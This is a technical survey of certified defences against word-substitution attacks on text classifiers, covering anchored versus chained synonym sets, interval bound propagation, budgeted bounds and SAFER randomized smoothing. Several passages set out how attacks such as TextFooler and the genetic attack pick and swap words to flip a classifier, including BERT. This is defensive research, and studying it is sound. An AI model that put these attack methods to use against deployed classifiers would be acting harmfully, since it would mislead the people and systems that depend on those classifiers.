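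The anchored set leaves out "The quick meal was cheap", a good sentence, because "quick" doesn't fit next to the original word "food". It can also include clashing pairs of replacements that chaining would exclude, so it isn't simply a smaller version of the chained set.

Semantic drift was the second main reason. If each replacement only has to resemble the word before it, the last word need not resemble the first.

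These two problems have different causes, and either can be solved without the other. Without the language model, and with no limit on the number of hops, the chained set contains every combination of reachable words. The original sentence determines this set, so a designer could write it as an anchored set with very long lists, but it would still allow the same drift. Conversely, a rule against changing a word twice keeps every word within one hop of the original, but the language-model scores can still depend on the order of changes. Anchoring therefore prevents drift through repeated replacement only when the lists stop at one hop.

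### What unlimited hops can reach

As a limiting case, Jia and colleagues also tested whether they could guarantee robustness by making the classifier treat all neighboring words as the same word. If neighboring words share one vector, the classifier can't tell them apart, so swapping one for another can't change its prediction. This sharing has to extend along chains. If A shares a vector with B, and B with C, then A and C share it too. The resulting groups are the connected components of the graph that links neighboring words.

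In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, one class contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". That was about three quarters of all words that had any neighbors, and the other 6,489 were in smaller classes. A sentiment classifier given only each word's class would have the same input for "a good film" and "a bad film".

Counter-fitting pushes "good" and "bad" apart directly, but it doesn't prevent a chain of substitutions from connecting them through other words. A single doubtful substitution is enough to merge two otherwise sensible groups of words. In an anchored set, doubtful substitutions can come only from the lists for the original sentence's words, whereas a chain can also use those on the lists for every word it passes through.

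The large class is an extreme case because Jia and colleagues built it without the language-model filter or any limit on hops. "Good" and "bad" could be two hops apart, or far more than the 20 hops the genetic attack can make. The result rules out unlimited chaining as a definition of "same meaning", but it doesn't measure how far a typical attack drifts.

### The search path and the reference text

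Whether a word-substitution attack is chained depends on the text against which it checks each candidate. Most attacks change one word at a time, but that alone doesn't make them chained. If every candidate must come from *S*(*x*, *i*), the search starts inside the anchored product set and stays there, because each step exchanges one permitted word for another. This holds even if the attack changes the same position twice, since the second replacement is also on the original word's list.

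Jia and colleagues kept the genetic algorithm as the search method, doubled its limit to 40 rounds, and confined it to their anchored sets. The attack still fooled normally trained classifiers on most IMDB reviews, so an attacker can defeat them without chaining substitutions.

TextFooler, another widely used attack, is anchored in its choice of words but less clearly anchored in its check on whole sentences. The attack, described in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), ranks the words of a text by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's scores, then visits each word once, starting with the most important. It collects up to 50 neighbors of the original word, keeps those with the same part of speech, and tests whether the sentence stays similar enough after the replacement. If no candidate changes the prediction, the attack keeps the one that most lowers the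 classifier's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word.

To test similarity, the attack uses a sentence encoder to turn two texts into vectors, then compares the vectors. Jin and colleagues describe this test, both formally and in prose, as a comparison of the altered text with the original. In their pseudocode, however, the attack compares each candidate with the current altered text, and uses the original only to choose among candidates that already change the prediction. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, describe the test as a comparison with the original and cite TextFooler as an example.

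A widely used software library shows how much such details matter. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, rebuild 16 published attacks as "recipes" made of interchangeable parts. Many of the checks in a recipe have a setting called `compare_against_original`. According to TextAttack's *Constraints API Reference*, "True" selects the original text as the reference and "False" selects the most recent version. A separate rule in TextAttack, `RepeatModification`, forbids changing a word that has already changed. Three recipes combine these parts as follows:

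| Recipe | Check on context or sentence | Compared with | Can a word change twice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues | Language model | Current text | No |
| Faster version based on Jia and colleagues | Language model | Original word | No |
| TextFooler | Sentence encoder | Current text | No |

The first recipe also measures word distance against the current text, which would normally allow chained substitutions. But it only replaces words that are still the original, so the distance is always measured from the original word. This version of the genetic attack therefore can't drift through repeated substitutions, and only the language-model check still depends on the order of changes. It differs from the attack that Jia and colleagues criticized, although both have the same name.

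In the library's benchmark, the faster version of the genetic attack succeeded on 73% of IMDB reviews, compared with the 97% that Alzantot and colleagues reported. Morris and colleagues had expected a lower rate because of the stricter language checks. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring because the two tests also used different language models and attacked different classifiers.

TextFooler compares each replacement with the latest text rather than the original, so a sentence's similarity to the original can decline as replacements accumulate. The TextFooler recipe in TextAttack compares windows of 15 words and lets each replacement turn the sentence vector by up to half a radian, about 29 degrees. Three replacements within the same window could therefore turn the vector by up to 86 degrees in total, even though each one passed the test.

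Even so, TextFooler's sentence check only removes candidates, so any text the attack returns is still a combination from its word lists. A certificate for all combinations of the original words' neighbors would cover every such text, but a certificate for lists that a language model has already filtered against the original might not. In the earlier example, the second certificate would miss "The quick meal was cheap", which an attack could find by checking "quick" beside "meal".

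Anchoring also doesn't guarantee strict substitution lists. Jin and colleagues require a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the original word and its replacement, but the library's recipe requires only 0.5. A similarity of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so a single anchored substitution could move further from the original word than two chained substitutions of 29 degrees each.

The search method usually matters much less than the set it searches. In their earlier reevaluation of these attacks, Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler's own search and a genetic search on film-review sentences classified by BERT, a pretrained language model. With TextFooler's original checks, its own search succeeded on 91.1% of sentences and the genetic search on 95.0%. With stricter checks on similarity and grammar, which allow fewer substitutions, the rates fell to 10.6% and 12.0%. Yoo and colleagues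 likewise compare search methods only within the same search space, and let each method change a word at most once.

### Both sets for one word

Take the sentence "The hotel was inexpensive", and suppose that only the last word can change, that no language model filters the candidates, and that the neighbor lists are as follows:

- "inexpensive": "cheap", "affordable"
- "cheap": "inexpensive", "shoddy"
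- "affordable": "inexpensive", "reasonable"
- "shoddy": "cheap", "awful"
- "reasonable": "affordable", "sensible"
- "awful": "shoddy"
- "sensible": "reasonable"

| Hops from "inexpensive" | Words first reached | In the anchored set? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | inexpensive | Yes |
| 1 | cheap, affordable | Yes |
| 2 | shoddy, reasonable | No |
| 3 | awful, sensible | No |
| 4 or more | none | – |

The anchored set has three sentences, which end in "inexpensive", "cheap" and "affordable". The chained set has seven, one for each word in the connected component, and includes "The hotel was awful". Each of the seven differs from the original in at most one word, so a count budget of one wouldn't exclude any of them.

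## How interval bound propagation certifies a product set

An anchored set fixes the synonyms for every position before any word changes, so a program can bound the effect of all the replacements without tracing an attacker's steps. Interval bound propagation (IBP) does this by computing lower and upper limits for every value in a neural network, layer by layer, over all allowed inputs. Researchers first developed IBP for images, where each pixel may vary within a small range. Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both adapted it to text in 2019, but the two groups enclosed the word vectors in different shapes, which matters when the number of word changes is limited.

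### From a list of words to a box

Write φ(*w*) for the vector that the classifier uses for the word *w*, and φ(*w*)<sub>j</sub> for the *j*-th number in it. For each position *i* and each coordinate *j*, Jia and colleagues take the smallest and largest values in the synonym set:

ℓ<sub>ij</sub> = min φ(*w*)<sub>j</sub> and *u*<sub>ij</sub> = max φ(*w*)<sub>j</sub>, over all *w* in *S*(*x*, *i*)

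For each position, these intervals form the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the vectors of all the allowed words. If vectors had only two coordinates, with "enjoyed" at (2, 1), "loved" at (3, 2) and "liked" at (1, 0), the box would run from 1 to 3 on the first coordinate and from 0 to 2 on the second. It would also contain points that match no word, such as (3, 0). These extra points don't make the proof invalid, but they can prevent the method from certifying a sentence even when no allowed substitution would change the model's prediction.

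A box suits a product set because both let each position vary independently. The smallest box around all the sentences in the product set combines the smallest boxes for the individual positions. Treating positions separately therefore adds no slack at the input, where all the slack comes from points inside each position's box that match no allowed word.

For the same reason, a box can't represent a count budget. Each limit ℓ<sub>ij</sub> depends on one replacement at one position, and a budget of one already allows every such replacement. The smallest box around the sentences with at most one change is therefore the same as the smallest box around the whole product set, which includes the sentences in which every replaceable word has changed. Huang and colleagues rejected boxes at the input for this reason.

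### From one layer to the next

Most layers of a network compute weighted sums. For a sum *a*·*v* + *b* with weights *a* and a constant *b*, the largest value combines the upper limits of the inputs that have positive weights with the lower limits of those that have negative weights. Jia and colleagues write the resulting interval as [μ − *r*, μ + *r*], where

μ = *a*·(ℓ + *u*)/2 + *b* and *r* = |*a*|·(*u* − ℓ)/2

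The box around the three words above has its center at (2, 1) and extends 1 in each direction. With weights (1, −1) and *b* = 0, μ = 1 and *r* = 2, so the interval runs from −1 to 3. But the true value is 1 for all three words, because their two coordinates rise and fall together, a relationship the box doesn't capture.

Three more rules cover the other operations in Jia and colleagues' networks:

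- Monotone functions never decrease as their input grows, so the new limits are the function's values at the old limits. The common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the interval from −1 to 3 into one from 0 to 3.
- For a product of two values, the limits are the smallest and largest of the four products of their end points. Multiplying a value between −1 and 3 by one between 2 and 4 gives a result between −4 and 12. LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and keep a running state, need this rule because they use multiplication to control how much of the state they retain.
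- Softmax converts a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and attention layers use it to decide how much each word counts. The weight of item *c* is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits, which gives exp(*u*<sub>c</sub>) / (exp(*u*<sub>c</sub>) + Σ<sub>j≠c</sub> exp(ℓ<sub>j</sub>)). The lower limit swaps the roles. If one score lies between 1 and 2 and the only other between 0 and 1, the first item's weight lies between 0.50 and 0.88.

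The rules for products and softmax were Jia and colleagues' addition. The other two came from work on images.

The final test uses only the limits on the classifier's output. A sentiment classifier can produce a single score and answer "positive" when the score is above zero. If the lower limit of the score is above zero, the classifier answers "positive" for every sentence in the set. With several labels, the lower limit of the correct label's score has to exceed the upper limit of every other label's score.

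Each rule gives the tightest possible interval for one operation whose inputs vary independently. In a real network, many values depend on the same words, so the intervals get looser with each layer. Huang and colleagues tested only shallow networks and expected looser intervals in deeper ones. Jia and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their weaker results with LSTMs, which compute one step per word.

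### Training a network that IBP can certify

IBP certifies almost nothing for a normally trained network, so Jia and colleagues change the training. A network normally learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. They minimize a mixture of two losses:

(1 − κ) × (loss on the original text) + κ × (upper limit of the loss over the box)

The boxes start at zero size and grow to full size during training. When Jia and colleagues used full-size boxes from the start, certified accuracy on their development reviews fell from 72.5% to 67.6% for a convolutional network, which applies the same calculation to each short run of words. For a bag-of-words network, which averages the word vectors and ignores their order, it fell from 68.8% to 46.6%.

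The network also learns a layer that transforms each word vector separately before the program draws the box. In the example above, a layer that subtracted the second coordinate from the first would give all three words the value 1, and the box would shrink to a point. Jia and colleagues couldn't get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy without such a layer, or when they drew the boxes before applying it.

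With both changes, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under the genetic attack was small for every type of network they tried:

| Task and network | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| SNLI, bag of words | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| SNLI, attention | 72.4% | 73.7% |

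These were the first such results for IMDB and SNLI, and they came with some loss of accuracy on unaltered texts. The convolutional network was underfitting, as it reached only 86% accuracy on its training reviews. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimization or tighter bounds might recover some of the loss.

The training also changed how many replacements the attack needed. Against a normally trained network, the attack sometimes succeeded only after many replacements, 15 in one review. Against the certifiably trained network, it either succeeded after a couple of replacements or not at all. The training largely stopped small changes in the classifier's score from adding up, but small changes in meaning can still add up because the training doesn't measure them.

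### Stretching the hull to fit a budget

To account for a budget of *R* replacements, Huang and colleagues start from the sentences with exactly one replacement. The original sentence's vectors, placed end to end, form *x*, and the *m*-th single replacement changes *x* by *d*<sub>m</sub>. For *R* = 1, they use the convex hull of *x* and all the points *x* + *d*<sub>m</sub>, which is the set of all weighted averages of those points. For a larger budget, they stretch this hull by a factor of *R*, keeping *x* fixed, so its corners are *x* and all the points *x* + *R* *d*<sub>m</sub>.

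The stretched hull contains every sentence within the budget. With *R* = 2, a sentence with two replacements lies halfway between two corners:

*x* + *d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> = ½(*x* + 2*d*<sub>1</sub>) + ½(*x* + 2*d*<sub>2</sub>)

The same averaging works for any *R*; if a sentence has fewer than *R* changes, the remaining weight goes to *x*. The number of corners depends only on the number of single replacements, so there is no need to list the combinations.

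But the corners are artificial inputs. At *x* + 2*d*<sub>1</sub>, one word has moved toward its replacement but twice as far, while the rest of the sentence is unchanged. If "film" is at 0 on some line and "movie" is at 1, the corner is at 2, where there may be no word. The certificate still has to hold there, so it would also cover a word two hops away that lay at that point, even though the anchored set doesn't include it.

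Huang and colleagues use the hull only for the first layer. They pass each corner through that layer, record the smallest and largest value of every output, and continue with ordinary intervals. Switching to intervals loses much of the budget's effect. Their word-level network applies its first layer to windows of five words and then averages the results. Each window's interval allows for the worst replacement within that window, stretched by a factor of *R*, and the average combines the worst cases of all the windows. Even with *R* = 1, the calculation can therefore include a different replacement in every part of a long sentence.

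### Finding the worst *R* replacements exactly

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, apply the budget at the end of the calculation instead. Their method bounds the network's output from below and above by linear functions of the word vectors. To get these functions, it replaces each curved or bent operation with straight lines that enclose it. If the input of a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, for example, its output is never above the line 0.75(*z* + 1) and never below zero. Combining such lines through all the layers gives a lower bound of the form

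score ≥ *b* + *a*<sub>1</sub>·φ(*x̃*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *a*<sub>L</sub>·φ(*x̃*<sub>L</sub>)

for every altered sentence *x̃*. Each word now contributes separately to the bound, so a program can find the worst choice of at most *R* replacements without trying the combinations. Xu and colleagues do this by dynamic programming, which solves a problem by building up the answers to smaller ones. Let *g*(*i*, *j*) be the lowest possible value of the constant *b* plus the first *i* contributions when exactly *j* of those words have changed. With no changes,

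*g*(*i*, 0) = *b* + *a*<sub>1</sub>·φ(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *a*<sub>i</sub>·φ(*x*<sub>i</sub>)

and for *j* ≥ 1, *g*(*i*, *j*) is the smaller of

- *g*(*i* − 1, *j*) + *a*<sub>i</sub>·φ(*x*<sub>i</sub>), which keeps word *i*, and
- *g*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + min *a*<sub>i</sub>·φ(*w*), which replaces word *i* with the worst alternative *w* on its list.

Impossible cases, such as changing two words when there is only one, have a value of infinity. The lower bound on the score is the smallest of *g*(*L*, 0), …, *g*(*L*, *R*).

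Suppose that a linear classifier gives a sentence a score of 1.5, and that the worst replacements at its four positions lower the score by 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, let the constant *b* be 1.5 and let the original words contribute zero. The recurrence then gives:

| Words considered | No changes | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | – |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
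| 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

With *R* = 2, the worst case is 0.1, which is still above zero, so the method certifies the sentence. Sorting the four drops and subtracting the two largest gives the same answer.

The stretched hull gives a worse limit because its worst corner moves the most damaging word twice as far, for a score of 1.5 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.3. A box charges for all four replacements and gives 1.5 − 1.9 = −0.4. Both methods fail to certify the sentence, although no permitted pair of replacements changes its label. The same classifier under other budgets gives:

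| Budget | Exact worst case | Stretched hull | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* = 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| *R* = 2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| *R* = 3 | −0.3 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| *R* = 4 | −0.4 | −2.1 | −0.4 |

The hull is exact for one replacement but looser than the box for three or more, because it multiplies the largest drop by the number of replacements, while the box counts each drop once. Both bounds are valid, so a program could compute both and use the tighter one.

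For a real network, the dynamic program finds the exact minimum of the linear bound, which may be well below the network's true minimum. In the version that Xu and colleagues recommend for training, IBP computes the intervals used to place the straight lines. Those lines must hold over the whole box, where every word can change, and the budget applies only when the program minimizes the final linear function.

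### What the budgeted methods achieved

Huang and colleagues trained with a budget of three and then checked their classifiers exhaustively. The results for synonym swaps on SST were:

| Training method | Unaltered sentences | Under attack, *R* = 3 | All versions checked, *R* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| With random swaps added | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| With attacks added | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
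| With the IBP worst case | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The last column shows true robust accuracy within the budget, so IBP itself may prove a smaller share of sentences robust. Compared with training on attacks, training with the IBP worst case raised robust accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences by 3.3 points. For typing errors, which have far larger perturbation sets, the gain in robust accuracy was 47.3 points.

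IBP also verified more sentences when Huang and colleagues gave the classifier counter-fitted word vectors, which place listed synonyms closer together. The largest increase, 33.2%, was for a normally trained network with a budget of one.

Xu and colleagues' experiments on SST show how much the type of bound matters. They tested Transformers, networks built around attention layers, and allowed up to six replacements:

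| Training | Bounds used for the certificate | Unaltered | *R* = 1 | *R* = 2 | *R* = 3 | *R* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Intervals | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Standard | Linear | 82.0% | 65.0% | 51.2% | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| Certifiable, for *R* = 6 | Intervals | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Certifiable, for *R* = 6 | Intervals, then linear | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

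The interval rows are constant, as they must be if a box can't express a budget. Linear bounds improve the normally trained Transformer's result from almost useless to substantial, and that result depends heavily on the budget. But for a normally trained LSTM, linear bounds certified no sentences, even with one replacement.

After certifiable training, the budget makes almost no difference even to the linear bounds. If a network's predictions already hold up when all the listed replacements are allowed at once, allowing only one adds little. Choosing a smaller budget therefore does little to raise certified accuracy, which weakens one practical reason for using a budget. A budget may still be worth having for its effect on meaning, since it excludes the sentences with the most replacements.

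### Moving synonyms closer together

Three later papers keep the anchored product set, with no limit on how many words can be replaced, and try to make classifiers less sensitive to the replacements in it. *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces EIBC, which adjusts the word vectors to shrink the boxes before IBP begins.

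An affine layer multiplies the widths of its input intervals by the absolute values of its weights, and functions such as ReLU never widen an interval. For a fixed network built from these layers and functions, the output width is therefore at most a constant times the width of the input boxes. Wang and colleagues measure the width around a word *w* by finding the largest difference between *w* and any of its synonyms on each coordinate, then adding up these differences. Training the word vectors to reduce this sum pulls synonyms together.

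Chains of synonym pairs can link words as different as "good" and "bad", so pulling the words in each pair closer together would also bring the ends of the chain closer. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second term that pushes each word away from randomly chosen words until they are a set distance apart. When they made that distance too small, accuracy on unaltered reviews dropped sharply.

They tested the vectors with a somewhat larger convolutional network than Jia and colleagues', on IMDB, on SST and on Yelp, a collection of business reviews. The certified accuracies were:

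| Training | IMDB | Yelp | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 76.73% | 88.72% | 69.15% |
| EIBC vectors, then standard training | 72.37% | 89.51% | 66.86% |
| EIBC vectors with IBP | 84.78% | 93.66% | 76.95% |

The vectors alone account for most of the result. With them, a single pass of standard training came close to the results of full IBP training, but more passes lowered certified accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also hid some of each word's synonyms during training and then certified against the full list. As they hid more synonyms, certified accuracy fell quickly for plain IBP but stayed fairly stable for EIBC vectors with standard training. This result partly answers the objection that a defender can't know the attacker's list. But the hidden words came from the same source as the others, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with a different dictionary.

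Higher certified accuracy here doesn't mean that the altered sentences are closer in meaning, because the substitution list is unchanged and the training treats every pair on it alike. If the list includes "breakfast" as a substitute for "dinner", the method moves their vectors together and makes it harder for the classifier to tell the words apart. That may be harmless for film reviews, but in a task where the difference matters, the certificate would become easier to obtain because the classifier had lost information it needed.

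The approach also hasn't carried over to large pretrained models. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation for BERT, whose attention layers make the interval bounds too loose.

### Bounding the slope and the curvature

Bouri and Saoud limit how steeply the network's outputs can change. Their Growth Bound Matrix, *M*, contains an upper limit for every first derivative, the rate at which output *i* changes with input coordinate *j*. If a replacement changes coordinate *j* by δ<sub>j</sub>, then output *i* changes by at most

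Σ<sub>j</sub> *M*<sub>ij</sub> |δ<sub>j</sub>|

Training adds the sum of all the entries of *M* to the loss. For an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, one pass through the IMDB training data took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for IBP. The method also did not reduce accuracy on unaltered reviews, where a convolutional network trained this way scored 90.2%, compared with 81.7% for IBP.

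The inequality could certify a product set if δ<sub>j</sub> were the largest change that any listed synonym makes in coordinate *j*. These changes would define a box centered on the original word and at least as large as Jia and colleagues' box. LSTMs would need a further bound, because Bouri and Saoud compute *M* only for the last step in each reading direction. Changing an early word also changes the running state that reaches the last step, and a certificate for the whole sentence would have to bound that effect through every step in between.

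The paper's convolutional network scored 84.3% accuracy on IMDB under one attack but only 76.3% under another, which takes its replacements from WordNet. These figures suggest that the penalty makes networks harder to fool, but they don't measure how many sentences the inequality can certify.

Bouri and colleagues add limits on the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slope itself changes. They collect these limits in a table *T*, the Smooth Growth Bound Tensor (S-GBT), and bound the change in output *i* by

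Σ<sub>j</sub> *M*<sub>ij</sub> |δ<sub>j</sub>| + ½ Σ<sub>j,k</sub> *T*<sub>ijk</sub> |δ<sub>j</sub>| |δ<sub>k</sub>|

The S-GBT paper describes the result as tighter certified robustness, but for a fixed network the formula gives a looser bound than the earlier one. The first sum already bounds the whole change, because *M* limits the slope everywhere in the region, and the second sum can only add to it. A second-order bound could be tighter if its first term used the actual slope at the original sentence, which may be much smaller than the limit in *M*. Any benefit of S-GBT as published has to come from training, where penalizing *T* favors smoother networks.

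The evidence for that benefit is weak. S-GBT's accuracies under attack leave out the sentences that the network already got wrong, while Bouri and Saoud describe theirs as coming from randomly sampled test sentences. Multiplying S-GBT's figures by its accuracy on unaltered text puts the two on roughly the same footing. Under the WordNet attack, this gives:

| Data and network | Growth Bound Matrix | S-GBT as reported | S-GBT, share of all sentences |
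|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 76.3% | 80.3% | about 64% |
| IMDB, two-way LSTM | 76.8% | 86.1% | about 76% |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 66.2% | 88.6% | about 56% |
| Yahoo! Answers, two-way LSTM | 67.0% | 88.0% | about 58% |

On this reading, S-GBT does worse than the method it extends in all four cases, as it does under the other two attacks in the paper. Its accuracy on unaltered text is also lower, by 9.5 percentage points for the convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers. The highest certified accuracy for IMDB among these bound-based methods is therefore still the 84.78% from 2023.

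## How randomized smoothing certifies a product set

Interval bounds have to pass through every layer of a network, and in large models such as BERT they become too loose to certify anything. Randomized smoothing uses only the classifier's outputs. It builds a new classifier that takes a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of a text, and it bounds how much any permitted substitution can shift the vote. Ye and colleagues applied this technique to synonym lists in SAFER (2020). SAFER limits the attacker to an anchored set but draws the words in the random copies from chains of synonyms, so the new classifier still votes on some texts with the meaning drift that anchoring keeps out of the perturbation set.

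### Voting over random replacements

Every word *w* has a noise set *P*(*w*), which contains *w* itself and the words that may replace it. To make a random copy of a sentence *X*, the program replaces each word independently with a member of its noise set, with every member equally likely. A base classifier, which can be any text classifier, then labels the copy. The smoothed classifier returns the label *c* with the highest *g*(*X*, *c*), the probability that a random copy of *X* gets the label *c*.

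The attacker may replace up to *R* words of the original sentence, each with a word from its synonym set *S*(*w*). The defender's program then uses the noise set to randomize the text it receives, with no information about whether that text has been altered.

A base classifier trained only on unaltered text would do poorly on such copies, so Ye and colleagues train it on randomly altered texts, each with the label of the original. For BERT, they retrain only the top layer.

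### How far the vote can move

Suppose that the noise sets of "film" and "movie" have 100 words each and share 90 of them. Their overlap is then 0.9. For each word, SAFER finds the synonym with the smallest overlap:

*q*(*w*) = min |*P*(*w*) ∩ *P*(*w′*)| / |*P*(*w*)|, over all *w′* in *S*(*w*)

It then multiplies the *R* smallest of these values in the sentence and subtracts the product from one:

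*q*<sub>X</sub> = 1 − (product of the *R* smallest *q*(*w*) in *X*)

The theorem states that *g*(*X*, *c*) changes by at most *q*<sub>X</sub>, for every label *c* and every altered sentence in the budgeted product set. It requires a word and each of its synonyms to have noise sets of the same size. The main idea of the proof takes four steps:

1. The original sentence and an altered one can each produce the same number of copies, and each copy is equally likely.
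2. The share of copies that both sentences can produce is the product of the overlaps at the changed positions. Unchanged positions have identical noise sets, so they don't reduce it.
3. The base classifier gives a shared copy the same label whichever sentence produced it, so shared copies contribute equally to both votes.
4. Only the remaining copies can make the votes differ. Their share is largest when the attacker changes the *R* positions with the smallest overlaps, and it is then *q*<sub>X</sub>.

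An attack could lower the top label's share by *q*<sub>X</sub> and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. SAFER therefore certifies a sentence if the gap between the two shares is greater than 2*q*<sub>X</sub>.

If a sentence has two replaceable words with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.95, and *R* = 2, the product of the overlaps is 0.855 and *q*<sub>X</sub> = 0.145. The gap between the top two labels' vote shares must then exceed 2*q*<sub>X</sub> = 0.29. With only two labels, the winning label needs more than 64.5% of the vote.

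Because the overlaps multiply, the requirement becomes harder to meet with every change. The table shows what happens when every changed word has the same overlap and there are two labels:

| Overlap of each changed word | Vote needed for one change | Vote needed for five changes | Most changes for any text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 70% | impossible | 3 |
| 0.90 | 60% | 91.0% | 6 |
| 0.95 | 55% | 72.6% | 13 |
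| 0.99 | 51% | 54.9% | 68 |

The last column follows because the gap can't exceed 1, even when every copy gets the same label. With an overlap of 0.95, 13 changes give 2*q*<sub>X</sub> = 0.973 and 14 give 1.025, so SAFER can't certify any text against more than 13 changes.

Ye and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight. For any pair of vote shares, there is a base classifier whose vote moves by the full amount the bound allows, so a better bound would need more information about the classifier than its vote shares. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for finding this worst case. The rule divides each copy's probability under the altered sentence by its probability under the original. The worst classifier is correct on the copies with the lowest ratios first, because those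 contribute least to the altered sentence's vote. With noise sets of equal size, the ratio is zero for copies that only the original can produce and one for shared copies, which is why SAFER's formula is simple. Noise sets of different sizes would give other ratios and a more complicated bound.

### Estimating the vote

A text of ordinary length has far too many possible copies to label them all, so SAFER labels a random sample of *n* and subtracts a correction from the observed gap. With *C* labels and an error rate of δ, the test becomes

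observed gap − 2*q*<sub>X</sub> > 2 √((ln(1/δ) + ln *C*) / 2*n*)

Ye and colleagues use 5,000 copies and an error rate of 1%. The correction is then 0.046 for two labels, so the sentence in the example needs an observed gap of 0.336, which requires about 3,340 of the 5,000 votes. The correction also lowers the limit for words with an overlap of 0.95 from 13 changes to 12.

The overlaps themselves involve no sampling. The program can compute them from the word lists alone, before it has seen a single vote.

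### Where the chains return

Ye and colleagues build each word's noise set from its connected component, the group of words linked to it by chains of synonyms. Using only the word's own synonym set would usually break the theorem's condition on size, since "film" might have four synonyms and "movie" seven. If the component has fewer than *K* members, the noise set is the whole component. Otherwise, the noise set contains the *K* members most similar to the word. The standard setting is *K* = 100.

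This construction guarantees that the noise sets of a word and its synonym are the same size. The two words always belong to the same component, so either both sets are the whole component or both have exactly *K* members.

In a component with fewer than *K* words, all the words share one noise set. Their overlap is 1, so replacing one with another adds nothing to *q*<sub>X</sub>. The vote is also the same whichever word is used, because each produces the same random copies.

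In the earlier example, "The hotel was inexpensive", the last word belonged to a component of seven words that also contained "shoddy" and "awful". With *K* = 100, all seven would share a noise set. Suppose the first three words never change, and the base classifier labels copies ending in "shoddy" or "awful" negative and copies ending in the other five words positive. The vote is then 5 to 2 for "positive" whichever of the seven words the text contains, so the smoothed classifier also labels "The hotel was awful" positive.

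The certificate for the original sentence is still valid, and its anchored set doesn't include "The hotel was awful". The mistake comes from the noise, which can replace a word at one end of a chain with the word at the other. Training can reinforce this mistake, because some training copies of a positive review containing "inexpensive" contain "awful" instead but keep the positive label.

Within small components, SAFER thus has the same effect as giving every linked word the same vector. Jia and colleagues found that doing this in their word graph would merge "good" with "bad". We can't infer the size of SAFER's components from the largest class in that graph, because the two graphs link words by different rules, and Ye and colleagues don't report component sizes.

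In larger components, the limit of *K* keeps the most distant words out of each noise set, and two words can have different votes. But the noise still extends well beyond the synonym list. A word with five synonyms in a component of several thousand words would have 94 noise words that the attacker can't substitute for it.

SAFER's success on long reviews must depend heavily on positions with complete overlap. When *K* = 100, the largest possible overlap below 1 is 0.99. If the attacker may change every word and there are two possible labels, SAFER can certify a review with at most 64 positions of incomplete overlap after the sampling correction. In a certified IMDB review of average length (229 words), at least 165 words therefore either have no synonyms or belong to a component so small that swapping its members doesn't change the vote.

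### The price of larger noise sets

Increasing *K* raises the overlap between noise sets, but it also fills the random copies with less similar words and brings more components under the size limit. Ye and colleagues measured the trade-off on IMDB with a convolutional network, allowing every word to change:

| *K* | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 |
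| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 |

Up to *K* = 100, the larger noise sets barely reduce accuracy on unaltered reviews. At *K* = 1,000, that accuracy falls by about 21 percentage points. The classifier is then so stable that its certified accuracy nearly equals its accuracy on unaltered reviews, but both are poor.

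Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) argue in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* that SAFER's noise connects many words with unrelated meanings, which makes it harder for the classifier to tell texts apart. In their experiments, accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% as they increased SAFER's noise to gain robustness. The results for *K* = 250 and above support this objection, but those for smaller values suggest that a moderate amount of mixing does little harm to film reviews. Reviews are an easy test, however. Unlike a single sentence about a hotel, a long review usually expresses its verdict many times, so a classifier can lose the meaning of several words and still get the label right.

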